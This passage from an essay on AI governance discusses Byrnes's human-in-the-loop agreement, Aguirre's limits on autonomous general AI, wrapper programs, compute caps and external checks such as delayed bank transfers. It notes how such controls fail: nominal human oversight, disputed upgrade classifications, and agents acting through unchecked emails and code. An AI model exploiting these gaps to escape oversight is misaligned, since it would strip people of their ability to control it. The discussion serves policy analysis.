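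Byrnes assumed in the post that somebody had already solved the technical problem of building an honest oracle, and he marked the post as low confidence from the start. In 2022 he added a note warning that it has some errors, which he didn't identify, and is "certainly not reflective of my current thinking". His point that people will need an agreement at some stage still seems sound. His claim about extra work has not held up well, at least for language models, because a wrapper takes so little code, though he had conceded that the barrier was "probably not that high".

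In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues against building AI systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. He would allow powerful tools that lack at least one of the three properties. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a chatbot can be general and intelligent without acting by itself. Aguirre would enforce this restriction partly through limits on computing power and stricter legal liability for systems that combine all three.

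Wrappers make Aguirre's line hard to enforce, because a capable chatbot already has two of the three properties and a short program can supply the third. Limits on computing power avoid some of this difficulty because they restrict how capable the underlying model can become, whatever wrapper somebody later adds. A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested controlling access to chips, since few factories make them and large computing centres use too much electricity to hide easily, but warned that this could backfire if unused chips piled up and somebody later put them all to work at once. Better training methods would also weaken any fixed limit, by letting developers build more capable models with the same computing power.

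Other comments raised problems that apply to any such agreement. One pointed out that people can technically remain in the loop while having little influence, which would satisfy Byrnes's rule about pixels but defeat its purpose. Another imagined a government or company that had gained a great deal from a series of upgrades to its AI. It would insist that the next upgrade kept the system narrow, even if told that it crossed the line, and especially if a competitor was about to make the same upgrade, and nobody has a test that would settle the argument.

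Complying also puts a company at a competitive disadvantage. In the 100-hour project, a company that kept full review would take about 12 times as long as a rival that dropped it. A rule requiring human approval would face much less resistance where the work itself is slow.

Some limits don't depend on the developer's cooperation. A bank can block transfers above a certain amount until a person confirms them, and a company that stores databases can delay deletions for a week. Neither needs to know which model or wrapper sent the instruction. These limits work only where an action has to pass through an organisation willing to check it, and an agent can do a lot with emails and code that nobody checks.
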